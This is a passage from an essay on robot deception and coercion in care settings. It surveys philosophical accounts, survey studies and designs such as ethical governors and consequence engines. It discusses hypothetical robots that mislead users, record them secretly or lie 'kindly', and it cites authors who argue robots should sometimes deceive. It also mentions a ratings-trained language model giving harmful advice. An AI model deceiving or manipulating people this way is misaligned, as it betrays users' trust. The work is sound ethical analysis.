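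Danaher builds on work by Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell on the norms of ordinary conversation. We expect people to be truthful, informative and relevant, but also somewhat tactful. If a friend asks what you thought of her poem, "you must have put a lot of work into it" is an evasion that most people would accept. Isaac and Bridewell therefore don't count it as deception, although the friend may well come away with a false belief.

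He sorts robot deception by what the signal is about:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot might exaggerate someone's illness to sell unnecessary treatment.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks, such as fear.
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability or inner state that the robot does have. In Danaher's main example, a robot turns its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording her.

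Danaher sees nothing philosophically special about external state deception and would judge a robot's lie about the world by the same standards as a person's. Hidden state deception worries him most because he thinks it can amount to betrayal. He uses the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as buying something in a shop, and thick ones, such as friendship, which come with duties of loyalty. A companion robot that laughs with Elsa and shares her memories invites the trust that belongs to a thick relation. If it also reports on her to a marketing department, it does something worse than a website that tracks her. Danaher says the robot owes its loyalty to Elsa, not to the manufacturer, which is outside the relationship.

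Many people will deny that anyone can have a thick relation with a robot. Danaher mentions an alternative that doesn't require one. Lawyers and trustees owe their clients loyalty without being their friends, and the law could place similar duties on robots or the companies that control them. He prefers his own account because such duties currently cover only a few professional relationships. But the professional model seems easier to defend as a constraint on robots, since Elsa deserves protection from a hidden camera whether or not she has become fond of the robot.

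### Four cases where the definitions disagree

Suppose Ada asks whether her son has called. He rang at ten this morning, but the robot is trying to get her to rest, so it replies that the phone hasn't rung since lunch. The table applies each definition to this case and three others: Asimov's Machine, which never warned Rama Vrasayana that a competitor would ruin his plant; the robot that looks away while recording; and a toy seal that a nursing-home resident takes for an animal.

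| | Ward and colleagues | London and Heidari | Sharkey and Sharkey | Danaher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but misleading answer | yes | yes, if she would have rung back | yes | yes |
| Silence | yes, compared with warning him | yes | if he relied on the Machine for warnings | if he had reason to expect a warning |
| Looking away while recording | only if the robot gains from what she does | yes, if she would have acted differently | yes | yes |
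| Toy seal taken for an animal | no | only if someone uses her belief to steer her | yes | usually no |

The misleading answer is the easiest case. The robot said nothing false, but it led Ada to believe that her son hadn't called. Isaac and Bridewell call this paltering, distracting someone with an irrelevant truth. A robot forbidden only to make false statements would soon learn to palter, so the constraint has to cover more than lying.

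Silence is harder to judge because everyone leaves most things unsaid. Under the formal definition, the signaller's intention depends on which alternative we compare its policy with. Compared with a policy of warning Vrasayana, the Machine's silence was deceptive if it kept quiet so that he would leave his plant as it was. If nobody thinks it should have warned him, there is no honest alternative to compare its silence with. As with the baseline problem for threats, somebody has to decide what the robot owed him. Requiring robots to disclose everything would bury people in information. It might be enough for a robot to disclose whatever a person asks about and whatever it predicts would change a decision she is about to make.

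The robot that looks away shows a weakness in the formal definition. Suppose engineers scripted the head movement, and the robot's reward doesn't depend on whether Ada gets undressed in front of it. The robot then intends nothing by turning its head, and a shield that examined its policy would find no deception. The company may still have chosen the movement to put her at ease while the robot records her. A check on the robot's intentions can therefore miss the deception that people would probably mind most, unless someone also examines the designers' reasons. London and Heidari's account applies directly to the company, as it does to Ada's son if he hides how much his monitoring device records.

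The disagreement about the toy seal is mostly over whether deception needs a deceiver. A seal that runs through fixed movements isn't an agent in Ward and colleagues' sense, so it cannot intend anything, but the resident's belief is still false. A nurse who told her that the seal would be sad if she didn't take her pills would be using that belief to influence her, and would be deceiving her on all four accounts.

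### Whether apparent feelings deceive

Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots cannot meet older people's social and emotional needs. As Bradwell and colleagues summarise the argument, a robot only imitates concern. It has no human frailties and cannot understand what it is to be mortal, so it cannot respond to someone's suffering with real feeling. The Sparrows called the use of robots as companions "akin to deception" and saw such plans as showing a "gross lack of respect for older persons". Their objection doesn't depend on a bad result. They would say that whoever gave Elsa the robot had failed to respect her, even if she enjoyed every evening with it and never found out that its concern was imitated.

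Sharkey and Sharkey agree that such robots can deceive, but they think deception in social robotics is wrong when it harms individuals and society, whether or not the deceiver benefits. One danger is that people overestimate what a robot can do. If Elsa's daughter believed that the robot understood distress, she might visit less often. London and Heidari list similar risks for language models that seem to have feelings. Users may disclose sensitive information, seek counselling from the model, or follow advice that conflicts with their own interests.

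Danaher denies that robots' apparent feelings are usually deceptive. He argues from what he calls ethical behaviourism, the view that behaviour is the best evidence that a feeling is real. He doesn't claim that feelings are only behaviour. His partner can't look into his mind to check that he loves her, so she has to go by what he does. He argues that we should apply the same standard to robots, because no other evidence outweighs behaviour. He imagines a person who turned out to have no brain tissue but behaved like any other adult. We would surely go on taking her feelings seriously, he argues, so we should do the same for a robot whose behaviour was equally rich and consistent.

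Danaher's argument works better for an imagined robot than for the ones on sale. He requires the behaviour to be complete and consistent, and a robot that says it is afraid of the off switch but shows no concern when someone drops it would fail that test. He would call such a robot unsophisticated rather than deceptive, unless its signals contradicted one another. We also often have evidence beyond the robot's behaviour. If engineers wrote the line "I am afraid" because it makes people hesitate, the robot would say it whether or not it felt anything, so the line is not evidence of its feelings. We have no comparable reason to doubt a dog's whimper. *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* objects instead that Danaher presents his view as an ethical theory but never considers whether this kind of deception is right or wrong.

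Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that people don't need false beliefs to respond to a robot's emotional signals. The signals trigger immediate reactions that help person and robot coordinate, much as people smile back at a smile. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* calls these reactions "partial deception". People who know that a machine isn't alive still begin to care for it or hesitate to hurt it, often without noticing the effect. The begging robot fits this description well, but a ban on deception wouldn't cover it if its listeners held no false belief.

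Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares such illusions to stage magic. The comparison is helpful because the audience enjoys being fooled and has agreed to it. Someone who buys herself a robotic cat is in much the same position. A resident with dementia may not be, because even if staff explain that the cat is a machine, she may forget by the next day.

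The two-part design could constrain what robots do without resolving much of this dispute. A robot might use a warm voice and a tilted head, as long as it answered truthfully when asked whether it had feelings and never claimed a feeling to change someone's decision. That would rule out the begging robot, but it wouldn't satisfy the Sparrows, who object to the role as well as to what the robot says in it.

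### How people judge the three types

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested how people react to Danaher's types of deception. They analysed answers from 498 participants recruited online, each of whom read one of three short stories.

In the story about external state deception, a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's asks when her husband will be home. He died three years ago, but her care robot tells her he will be back soon. In the story about hidden state deception, a guest stays in a rented house where a cleaning robot secretly records video. In the story about superficial state deception, a robot working in a shop helps a colleague carry a couch and complains that it will be sore tomorrow. The colleague tells it to stop and gets another worker to help.

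| | Lie about the husband | Secret recording | Claim to be sore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval (−100 to 100) | 23 | −75 | −39 |
| Average deceptiveness (0 to 100) | 62 | 78 | 60 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Said that nothing could justify it | 6% | 36% | 23% |

People rated the lie about the husband and the claim to be sore as about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the claim. Many people therefore judge whether something is deceptive separately from whether it is wrong. Average approval of the lie was mild, but opinions varied enormously, with a standard deviation of 59 points. Most people who justified the lie said it prevented harm or spared the woman's feelings.

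Rosero and colleagues had expected more uncertainty about the sore robot, since philosophers disagree about such cases, but the share of unsure readers was similar in each group, at between 20 and 23 per cent. Most readers of the recording story also blamed someone besides the robot, and 111 of the 161 named the owner or manager of the house. This supports the view that a definition of deception limited to the robot's own intentions would miss something people care about.

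The cleaning robot in the story records, and nobody tells the guest. It doesn't look away or say anything misleading, so on a strict reading of Danaher's definition, which requires a signal, this is closer to silence than to hidden state deception. Nearly three-quarters of readers still called it deceptive.

The study's main weakness is that each type of deception appeared in only one story. Secret filming in a bedroom would be objectionable even if nobody counted it as deception, and the robot that seemed sore left another person to carry the couch, while the lie had a kind motive. The averages may therefore reflect participants' views of privacy, shirking and kindness as much as their views of the types of deception. Only 60 to 72 per cent of participants in each group clearly identified the behaviour the researchers had in mind.

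Rosero and colleagues mention a real case that fits the strong reaction to hidden recording. In 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner had photographed people at home, including someone on the toilet. Contractors labelled the pictures to train software, and some of the pictures ended up in social media groups. The manufacturer, iRobot, said that the people had agreed to the collection of images, but a signed agreement can make a camera legal even if its owner doesn't know what it does.

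### Asking the people who might be deceived

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, studied emotional deception with real robots over several weeks. They took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to two retirement villages and analysed results from 14 residents aged 61 to 90. Each had eight sessions of five to eight minutes over four weeks, in which Pepper talked about the Seven Wonders of the ancient and modern worlds. An experimenter secretly prompted it to continue at the right moments.

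Ten participants had four sessions with a neutral Pepper and four with an emotional one, in varying order. To seem happy, the emotional version spoke faster and at a higher pitch, raised its chin and made larger gestures, and it did the opposite to seem sad. The other four participants met only the neutral version.

The researchers measured deception indirectly, reasoning that people deceived by the emotions might see Pepper as more intelligent or more of a social being. The ten rated it as more of a social being than the four did (p = 0.046). But their ratings after the emotional sessions did not differ significantly from their ratings after the neutral ones, which is hard to explain if the emotions caused the difference. The two questionnaires had 13 scales in total. If the scales were independent and the emotions had no effect, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would still be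 about 49 per cent.

At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked the 14 participants whether Pepper had been deceptive. Three said yes, but found this acceptable because Pepper would otherwise have seemed too much like a machine. Most of the others said no, mainly because they knew Pepper was a machine. The only two participants who were highly attached to the robot were among the three who said yes. Recognising the deception evidently didn't prevent their attachment, though two people are too few to support a general claim.

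Interviews like these miss complete deception, because a person whom a robot has completely deceived will say that it hasn't deceived her. The formal definition of belief suggests a better test. Researchers could show half the participants how the robot produces its emotions, then see whether they talk to it or confide in it less than the others do. If both groups behave the same way, the emotions probably didn't influence them through a false belief. The group that van Maris and colleagues studied was also at fairly low risk. Thirteen of the 14 were married or in a relationship and said they weren't lonely, and the robot's emotions were mild by design.

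In 2018, Bradwell and colleagues surveyed younger adults, who might one day buy a robot for a relative. Visitors to an exhibition on intimacy handled Paro and three cheaper robotic pets, and 67 of them, with an average age of 28, filled in a questionnaire. In response to an open-ended question about ethical concerns, 60 per cent reported none, and only four people raised deception. When the researchers listed possible concerns and asked for a rating from 1 to 7, deception averaged 3.44, well below unequal access for people with less money (4.72) but not negligible. The difference suggests that many people hadn't thought about deception until somebody mentioned it.

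More than half of the visitors would have bought a robotic pet for an older relative. Manufacturers can infer that worries about deception are unlikely to hurt sales. But this is not evidence against the Sparrows' view, because the visitors were not the people who might mistake the pet for an animal. Danaher makes a similar point about surveys of what people expect from robots, which record the attitudes people have, not the ones they ought to have. On his definition, though, whether a signal deceives depends on what people expect, so their opinions do matter. A survey can establish, for example, whether nearly everyone takes a robot's averted eyes to mean that it has stopped watching.

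Care staff see more of what happens when residents mistake a robot for a real pet. In *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings*, Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues (2023) reanalysed interviews with 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Only seven had used a pet robot with residents, and the others relied mostly on a short video. The original interviews were about how to introduce the robots and did not focus specifically on ethics.

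Most of those interviewed described the robots as realistic, and some thought residents were more likely to accept a realistic robot. One said that a robot has to look like the animal it mimics, especially for somebody with dementia. The robots' critics consider this same realism deceptive. Interviewees also said that residents smiled and seemed happier when they saw the robotic cat. One care professional described a woman who became so possessive of her robot that she wouldn't let anyone else hold it, while other residents who thought it was a real animal wanted a turn. The staff tried to get more robots. That may well have been kind, but the study includes no interviews with residents, so it can't show how they would have felt about being given a machine that they took for a living animal.

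## Forbidden or merely costly: how strict the two prohibitions should be

Nursing-home staff who let a resident believe that her robotic cat is alive have presumably decided that her pleasure is worth the false belief. Whether a robot may make the same judgement depends on how strictly its designers forbid deception. An absolute ban stops the robot from deceiving anyone, whatever the benefit. A threshold ban allows deception only when it would prevent a harm above a set size. A penalty allows deception but deducts a fixed number of points from the robot's score each time. Designers can restrict coercion in the same three ways.

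Suppose the man with diabetes ignores every reminder, and the robot considers telling him that the cake has gone mouldy. The table uses invented figures for how much the lie would add to his welfare, with a penalty of 10 points and a threshold of 100.

| What the slice would do | Gain from the lie | Penalty of 10 | Threshold of 100 | Absolute ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make him a little tired tomorrow | 2 | no lie | no lie | no lie |
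| Give him a bad night | 15 | lie | no lie | no lie |
| Put him in hospital | 60 | lie | no lie | no lie |
| Kill him | 500 | lie | lie | no lie |

A penalty of any fixed size permits a lie once the expected benefit is large enough. In this table, a penalty of 100 would give the same results as the threshold. The two differ when many small benefits add up. If a robot could benefit 20 residents by 6 points each by falsely announcing that the kitchen has run out of cake, the total benefit would be 120, and a penalty of 100 would not stop it. A threshold based on the harm to each person would stop it, because no one would lose more than 6 points without the lie.

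A penalty also makes the robot lie too often when its estimates are wrong, even if they are right on average. Suppose that on 20 of 1,000 evenings the lie would be worth 12 points, and on the other 980 only 4. A robot that knew this would lie 20 times. Now suppose its estimate is 8 points too high on a tenth of the evenings of each kind, 8 points too low on another tenth, and correct on the rest. It will lie on 18 of the 20 evenings, and also on 98 of the 980, because 4 + 8 is more than the penalty of 10. That makes 116 lies, and 98 of them are mistakes by the robot's own standard.

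A threshold ban has a similar weakness, because real emergencies are rare. If a lie would save the man's life on one evening in 10,000, and the robot wrongly believes it would on one evening in 1,000, the robot will tell about ten needless lies for each one that saves him. Ten needless lies about cake may be acceptable to save a life, but under the same rule for force, robots would needlessly restrain about ten people for each one they saved.

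An absolute ban avoids these errors because the robot never has to estimate what a lie would gain. The ban's drawback, shown in the last row of the table, is smaller than it looks because a robot that may not lie can still shout, phone the man's doctor, or refuse to fetch the cake. The ban leads to a death only when all of these fail and a lie would have worked.

### Nozick and Kant on absolute limits

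Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives the best-known argument for treating such limits as constraints instead of goals. A robot whose goal was to minimise coercion would coerce one person to prevent five others from being coerced, but a robot bound by what Nozick calls a side constraint would not. He argues that people are separate individuals, each with only one life. When one person suffers so that others can benefit, there is no larger being who gains overall, so the others' benefit doesn't compensate the person who suffers.

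Critics reply that if coercion is so bad, it seems irrational to forbid one coercive act that would prevent five others. This objection is serious for people but weaker for a robot, which would have to predict what five other people were about to do, and which anyone could provoke into using force by giving it false information. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, reads Nozick as an absolutist about coercion, but Nozick leaves open in a footnote whether a constraint might be overridden to avert a catastrophe.

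His argument also doesn't cover the cake. The man deceived would also be the one who benefits, so nobody would be sacrificed for anyone else. The reason not to lie to him has to be that how he spends his evening is up to him.

Immanuel Kant's argument does apply to such lies. In a 1797 essay, he considers a murderer who asks a man whether his intended victim, the man's friend, is hiding in the man's house. Kant holds that the man must not lie even then. He argues that truthfulness is a duty to everyone, because agreements and rights depend on people being able to rely on what others say. He adds that a liar is answerable for the results, so if the friend has slipped out unnoticed and the lie sends the murderer into the street, where he finds the friend, the liar shares the blame.

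The point about blame is weak, since someone who truthfully reveals the hiding place can also foresee what will follow. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, keeps Kant's general approach but reaches a different answer. He tests a reason for acting by asking whether it would still make sense if everyone with that reason acted on it. Lying for convenience fails, because nobody would believe such lies. Lying to protect a refugee passes, because the authorities might stop believing what people told them but still wouldn't learn where the refugee was.

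For robots, this test comes close to predicting what would actually happen, because a company can install the same policy in every robot it sells. If 500 robots told people that their cake was mouldy whenever skipping it would be good for them, the owners would eventually find out and start ignoring true warnings about mould. Lying to an intruder who asks where Ada is hiding would do no such damage. An exception for intruders therefore seems defensible given Kant's own concern for trust, but the robot would need to be fairly sure that the man at the door was an intruder and not, for example, a relative.

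### When the robot only might be breaking the rule

A robot can rarely be certain how Ada will take a sentence, so an absolute ban on misleading her needs a rule for sentences that only might do so. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raises this problem for absolute rules in general, and Huemer sets out three answers. If the ban covers any sentence with some chance of misleading her, the robot can hardly speak. If it covers only sentences that are certain to mislead her, it will almost never apply. If it applies above some level of risk, such as 5 per cent, the robot can keep every sentence below that level and still be likely to mislead her at some point during the day.

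The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes Smith and Jackson's example of the third difficulty. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop them is to shoot them. A moral theory permits killing a deliberate murderer but absolutely forbids killing someone who doesn't know what he is doing. Suppose the theory accepts a risk of up to 10 per cent, and each skier has an independent 6 per cent chance of being innocent. The theory then allows each shot, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is

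1 − 0.94² = 11.6%

so it forbids shooting both. If a marksman could hit both with one bullet, the theory would forbid that single shot, although it allows each of two separate ones. For a talkative robot, the risk adds up much further. If each sentence has a 1 per cent chance of misleading Ada, and she hears a hundred sentences a day, the chance that at least one misleads her is 63 per cent.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch answered that the limit should apply to each person separately, which would permit shooting both skiers. This doesn't help with Ada, who hears all hundred sentences. Huemer also objects that a limit for each person favours spreading risks. With a limit of 5 per cent, a company could expose 500 owners to a 4 per cent risk each, and expect to mislead 20 of them, but could not expose one owner to a 6 per cent risk.

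Any particular limit can also seem arbitrary. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive one. In his example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Tarsney treats keeping a promise as infinitely good and breaking one as infinitely bad. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. When the chance of a promise is at least one half, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels, so the person should paint. Below one half, this argument doesn't rule out the game. A limit could come from reasoning like this, but one half is far too lax for a robot, because it would let the robot say things that had a 49 per cent chance of misleading Ada.

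A more useful proposal combines a penalty with a cap on benefits. In the encyclopedia's example, the value of saving lives can never exceed 100, however many people are saved, while killing an innocent person carries a penalty of 1,000. No benefit can then justify knowingly killing an innocent person, but a large enough benefit can justify a risk of up to 10 per cent of killing one, since 10 per cent of 1,000 is 100. With the same figures for deception, a robot would never tell an outright lie, even if it overestimated the benefit, because no estimate can exceed the cap. The drawback is that further benefits hardly count near the cap, so the robot would give little more weight to helping 100 people than to helping 50.

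Designers could also apply the absolute ban only to deception that the robot intends. If Ada misunderstood an honest remark, the robot would have broken no absolute rule and could correct the misunderstanding. Huemer doubts that people can be certain of their own intentions, but engineers could at least check a robot's intentions with the behavioural test that Ward and colleagues proposed. Adding exceptions to a ban would bring back uncertainty, however. For example, a robot that may use force against an attacker has to decide how sure it must be that a man raising his arm is attacking rather than reaching for a shelf.

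### Kind lies in care

In "Robot Lies in Health Care" (2015), Andreas Matthias argues against an absolute ban on misleading people about what a robot can do. He derives four criteria for permissible deception from an analysis of trust and autonomy, and holds that deception is sometimes even the right thing to do. Isaac and Bridewell go further in "White Lies and Silver Tongues" (2017). They argue that robots must be able to deceive to fit into human society, where a good deal of tact is technically deceptive. In their view, people should judge a statement by the ulterior motive behind it, not by its accuracy.

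Judging a lie by its motive works well enough when the lie is about a friend's poem, but it is risky for a robot that maximises welfare, because nearly all its lies will have a kind motive. The language model that Williams and colleagues trained on users' ratings almost always cited the user's well-being when it gave harmful advice.

Medical ethicists often take a middle position. *Justifying Clinical Deception* accepts that doctors may sometimes deceive patients and families, but puts the burden of proof on the deceiver. This resembles an enforced threshold ban, because a doctor may have to defend the lie to colleagues. A robot alone with a patient at night would decide for itself whether its lie was justified.

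Probably the hardest case for an absolute ban on deception is a woman with Alzheimer's disease who asks when her dead husband will be home. Telling her he is dead could make her grieve all over again each evening. But the ban doesn't require the robot to tell her, since the robot would not be causing her false belief. It could say that she must miss him and ask how they met. If she asks directly whether he is alive, it could fetch a nurse.

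Some families will find this evasive, and it won't always calm her. One way to allow the kind lie is to let the person choose it while she still can. If Ada says now that she never wants a robot to remind her that her husband has died, a later lie would follow her instructions. That exception seems safer than a threshold, because the robot doesn't have to estimate the benefit of lying.

### Eight ways to answer a "no"

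Carers of people with dementia face such choices every day, when someone refuses a shower, a meal or a new device. Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, recommends that they normally accept the refusal. For cases where they can't, he lists eight ways to influence the person, ranging from mild methods to coercion. The table gives his examples for various devices and his view of using each method to get someone to accept a robot.

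| Method | Example | For a robot? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Personalised information | Explain the device at the person's own level | yes |
| 2. Rephrasing the question | Say that it's just a test, and ask if she'd like to try | yes |
| 3. Rational persuasion | Explain that help will come faster if she falls | yes |
| 4. Nudging | Present the device as standard for people her age | yes |
| 5. Incentive | Say her children will send chocolates if she uses it | perhaps |
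| 6. Appeal to authority | Say that it's doctor's orders | perhaps |
| 7. Deception | Lay a new floor without mentioning its fall sensors | no |
| 8. Coercion | Tag her with a GPS tracker | no |

For ordinary care, Nordgren would allow coercion only as a last resort, when dementia is most advanced and the need is urgent and essential. His example is a person who breaks a bone in a fall and refuses to go to hospital. He rules out deception and coercion for robots because robots are not essential to survival, health or hygiene, and because human carers are a better alternative. He is less strict about fall detectors, and thinks deception or coercion might be justified for someone who falls very often. He doubts that anyone should hide a GPS tracker in a person's shoes, since somebody could walk with the person instead.

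His reasons concern what the device is for, so they may not apply to every robot. A robot that gives insulin is doing essential work, and his principles might sometimes justify a carer in deceiving a patient to get such work done. The argument about human carers is also weaker when the robot is alone with the patient, as it may be at night.

The milder methods can also involve deception. "This is just a test" is a lie if the staff intend to leave the device in place, and "doctor's orders" is a lie if no doctor gave the order. A robot strictly forbidden to deceive could use these methods only when the words were true.

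Nordgren places deception one step below coercion, but there is a case for reversing the order for robots. Ada knows when a robot is holding a door shut, so she can protest, and her son can ask about it the next day. If the robot lies well, nobody will complain, so the company will never learn that its threshold was too low.

### Minimal force against wrongdoing

Hooker offers a principled exception to a ban on force. Under his interference principle, coercion that prevents unethical behaviour doesn't violate the other person's autonomy, as long as it is minimal and prevents nothing else. He thinks someone who acts unethically has no coherent reason for the act, so stopping him doesn't interfere with a real exercise of autonomy. A bystander may grab a mugger's arm, but may not tie up and gag a man who is about to lie on his tax return, because that would also stop him from doing many innocent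 things.

Hooker calls this problem overkill. He allows somewhat more force when the other person would use it if their roles were reversed. For instance, a householder may tie up a burglar if the burglar would tie up someone wrecking the burglar's house.

The principle doesn't allow a robot to hold the cupboard shut, since eating cake wrongs nobody. If one care-home resident is about to hit another, the robot may catch his arm, but may not lock him in his room for the week. But Hooker counts a very broad range of behaviour as unethical, including lying for convenience. If Ada told her son that she had bathed when she hadn't, a robot that cut off the call at that moment would not, on this principle, violate her autonomy. Hooker notes that coercion can be wrong for other reasons, but a robot's designers would do better to limit the exception to physical danger to someone else.

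Accidents need different treatment. In Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson argue that a robot might be right to push a child down to keep him from running in front of a car. An absolute ban on force would forbid this. On Hooker's account, pulling someone out of the path of a car he hasn't seen doesn't violate his autonomy, because he planned to cross only if the road was clear. Designers could therefore define the ban to exclude such rescues. They would have to keep the exclusion narrow, or the robot could decide that the man with diabetes planned to eat cake only if it was good for him. London and Heidari's conditions for justified paternalism would block that reasoning, because he already knows the risk.

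### The Andersons' medication robot

The Andersons programmed a NAO robot to weigh duties against one another instead of obeying absolute rules. The robot, described in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, reminds a patient to take medicine. Its three duties are to make sure the patient gets the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. The Andersons assume the patient is a competent adult. Reminding him too often, or telling his doctor too soon, violates the duty to respect his autonomy.

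They gave a learning program cases in which people had judged which decision was right, and the program worked out a general principle that fitted those judgments, so they didn't choose the weights themselves. Under this principle, the robot should challenge the patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote his welfare.

A doctor or other overseer enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how long that harm would take to develop. They also enter the greatest benefit of the dose and how long it takes to lose that benefit. The robot recalculates its duties as time passes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the harm of missing an antibiotic rises steadily from 0 at noon to 2 at eight in the evening, and that the robot's principle requires another reminder at 0.5 and a message to the doctor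 at 1. The robot reminds the patient at noon, and he refuses. It reminds him again at two and emails the doctor at four. If the drug is only a painkiller, the harm may never reach 0.5, so the robot leaves him alone. AZoRobotics reports that the real robot backs off in such cases.

Later versions weighed more considerations. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) implemented the approach in both a simulated and a physical robot. Slides by the Andersons, published by Internet2 (2017), show how such a robot scores six actions against seven duties when a reminder is due. This table leaves out the three duties on which every action scores 0.

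| Action | Keep commitments | Stay ready for work | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge its battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Remind** | **1** | **−1** | **−1** | **0** |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot's principle selects the reminder. Charging, reminding and seeking a task all total −1, so adding up the scores would not decide between them. In this situation, the principle therefore ranks keeping a commitment above both staying charged and finding other useful work.

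The robot can let other considerations outweigh autonomy, as in the penalty design, but its available actions don't include lying or force. In practice, it therefore follows the two-part design, weighing only acceptable means. Notifying the doctor is the most questionable action on the list, unless the patient has agreed in advance to what the robot reports. The method also depends on the overseer's figures. If a cautious doctor doubles the estimated harm, the robot will repeat its reminders sooner and report the patient earlier.

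### Critics of moral machines

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued in 2018 that the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents, machines that make ethical decisions, are unconvincing. In Poulsen and colleagues' account of their critique, a machine can work in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Corti, for example, is a system that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is reporting a heart attack, but a person decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that if the aim is only to prevent harm, engineers can call that safety without bringing in ethics.

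The Andersons reply that ethics is about finding the best action, not only avoiding harm. They think their robots lack the qualities needed to be responsible for their actions, and want the designers and builders to be blamed for any unethical behaviour. They also consider it wrong to fool vulnerable people into thinking a robot has feelings for them. Their example of an eldercare robot in a home with no trained carer is a fair answer to the comparison with Corti, since nobody is there to make the final decision. But Alan Winfield, a roboticist who contributed to the same paper, doubts that using such machines in the real world would be wise. He said that in 2019 only a handful of laboratory prototypes made explicit ethical decisions.

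The Andersons accept that machines should not make decisions on their own where ethicists disagree about what is right. This limit would stop a robot from deciding on its own whether to tell the lie about the dead husband, because people's opinions about it vary enormously. It also means that the robot learns only from fairly easy cases and may not recognise a hard one.

Even a robot that recognises a hard case has to do something while it waits for a person to decide. The woman is asking about her husband now, and the nurse may be twenty minutes away. An absolute ban is most useful as a default during this wait. The robot can call the nurse, stay with the woman and listen to her without having to work out whether a lie would be justified this time.

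## Checking a robot's actions against formal rules

A ban on force or lying has no effect unless some part of the robot stops the forbidden action in time. Engineers can filter each action just before the robot carries it out, simulate its consequences, limit the average rate of violations, or prove in advance that the robot's program will never choose a violation. They developed these methods mostly for physical dangers such as collisions, and threats and lies are harder to detect.

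### A filter between the decision and the motors

The ethical governor is a filter that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for armed military robots. Zyga (2012), in *How to make ethical robots*, traces its name to the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. When the robot's controller proposes an attack, the governor turns sensor readings into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is near a cultural landmark", and compares them with a list of prohibitions from the laws of war. If a prohibition applies, the governor blocks the attack and reports the reason. In one simulation, a drone's controller proposed attacking enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark.

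The governor guarantees that the robot will not carry out an attack that its own statements show to be forbidden. If the sensors miss a cemetery, for example, the guarantee does not prevent an attack there. Arkin told Zyga that perception was one of the main difficulties, including distinguishing combatants from other people.

Shim and Arkin's *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* adapts the governor for health care. Parkinson's disease can stiffen people's faces, so caregivers may misread how a patient feels and treat him with less respect. The robot would sit in on sessions between patient and caregiver and step in when someone's dignity was at risk. It has six rules, each based on something a sensor can detect. The patient must not yell, swear, interrupt or stay silent for too long. He must remain until the session ends, and everyone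 must be safe. The robot treats the patient as yelling if his voice stays well above its average volume for long enough, and as having left if his seat sensor detects no pressure for a set time.

Five of these rules restrict the patient, and none restricts the robot. If he gets up because he wants to stop, the robot treats this as a violation and asks him to come back. A robot meant to support freedom shouldn't treat leaving as a fault, even if a request isn't coercion. An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the rules warned against blaming patients. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Could Act as Ethical Mediators Between Patients and Caregivers* reports that the researchers planned to add physiological data to read people's emotions better. Shim's *Intervening Ethical Governor* describes the evaluation, which consisted of interviews with people aged 60 or older who had watched videos of simulated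 sessions. The interviews could show whether the robot's behaviour seemed appropriate to them, but not whether it protected any patient's dignity.

A governor also enforces only the rules that its designers choose. Zyga reports that Arkin and two colleagues think robots should sometimes deceive people, for instance to treat someone with Alzheimer's disease. Their governor could enforce a ban on such deception, but they would probably leave the ban out.

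### Simulating the consequences first

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014), the robot has a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts how each possible action would affect the robot and people nearby. In the paper's example, a person is walking towards a hole, and the robot has four possible actions. The engine rates the danger of each action from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

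| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses whatever is least dangerous for the person. In this case it goes right and bumps into her on purpose, because a slow collision is less dangerous for her than a fall.

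Winfield and colleagues tested this with small wheeled robots, one or two of which stood in for people, and a virtual hole in the floor. Every half-second, the engine could simulate about 30 possible actions, each ten seconds ahead. When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When one stand-in headed for the hole, the robot always intercepted it. When two headed for the hole at once, the robot saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent of 33 runs and both in 9 per cent.

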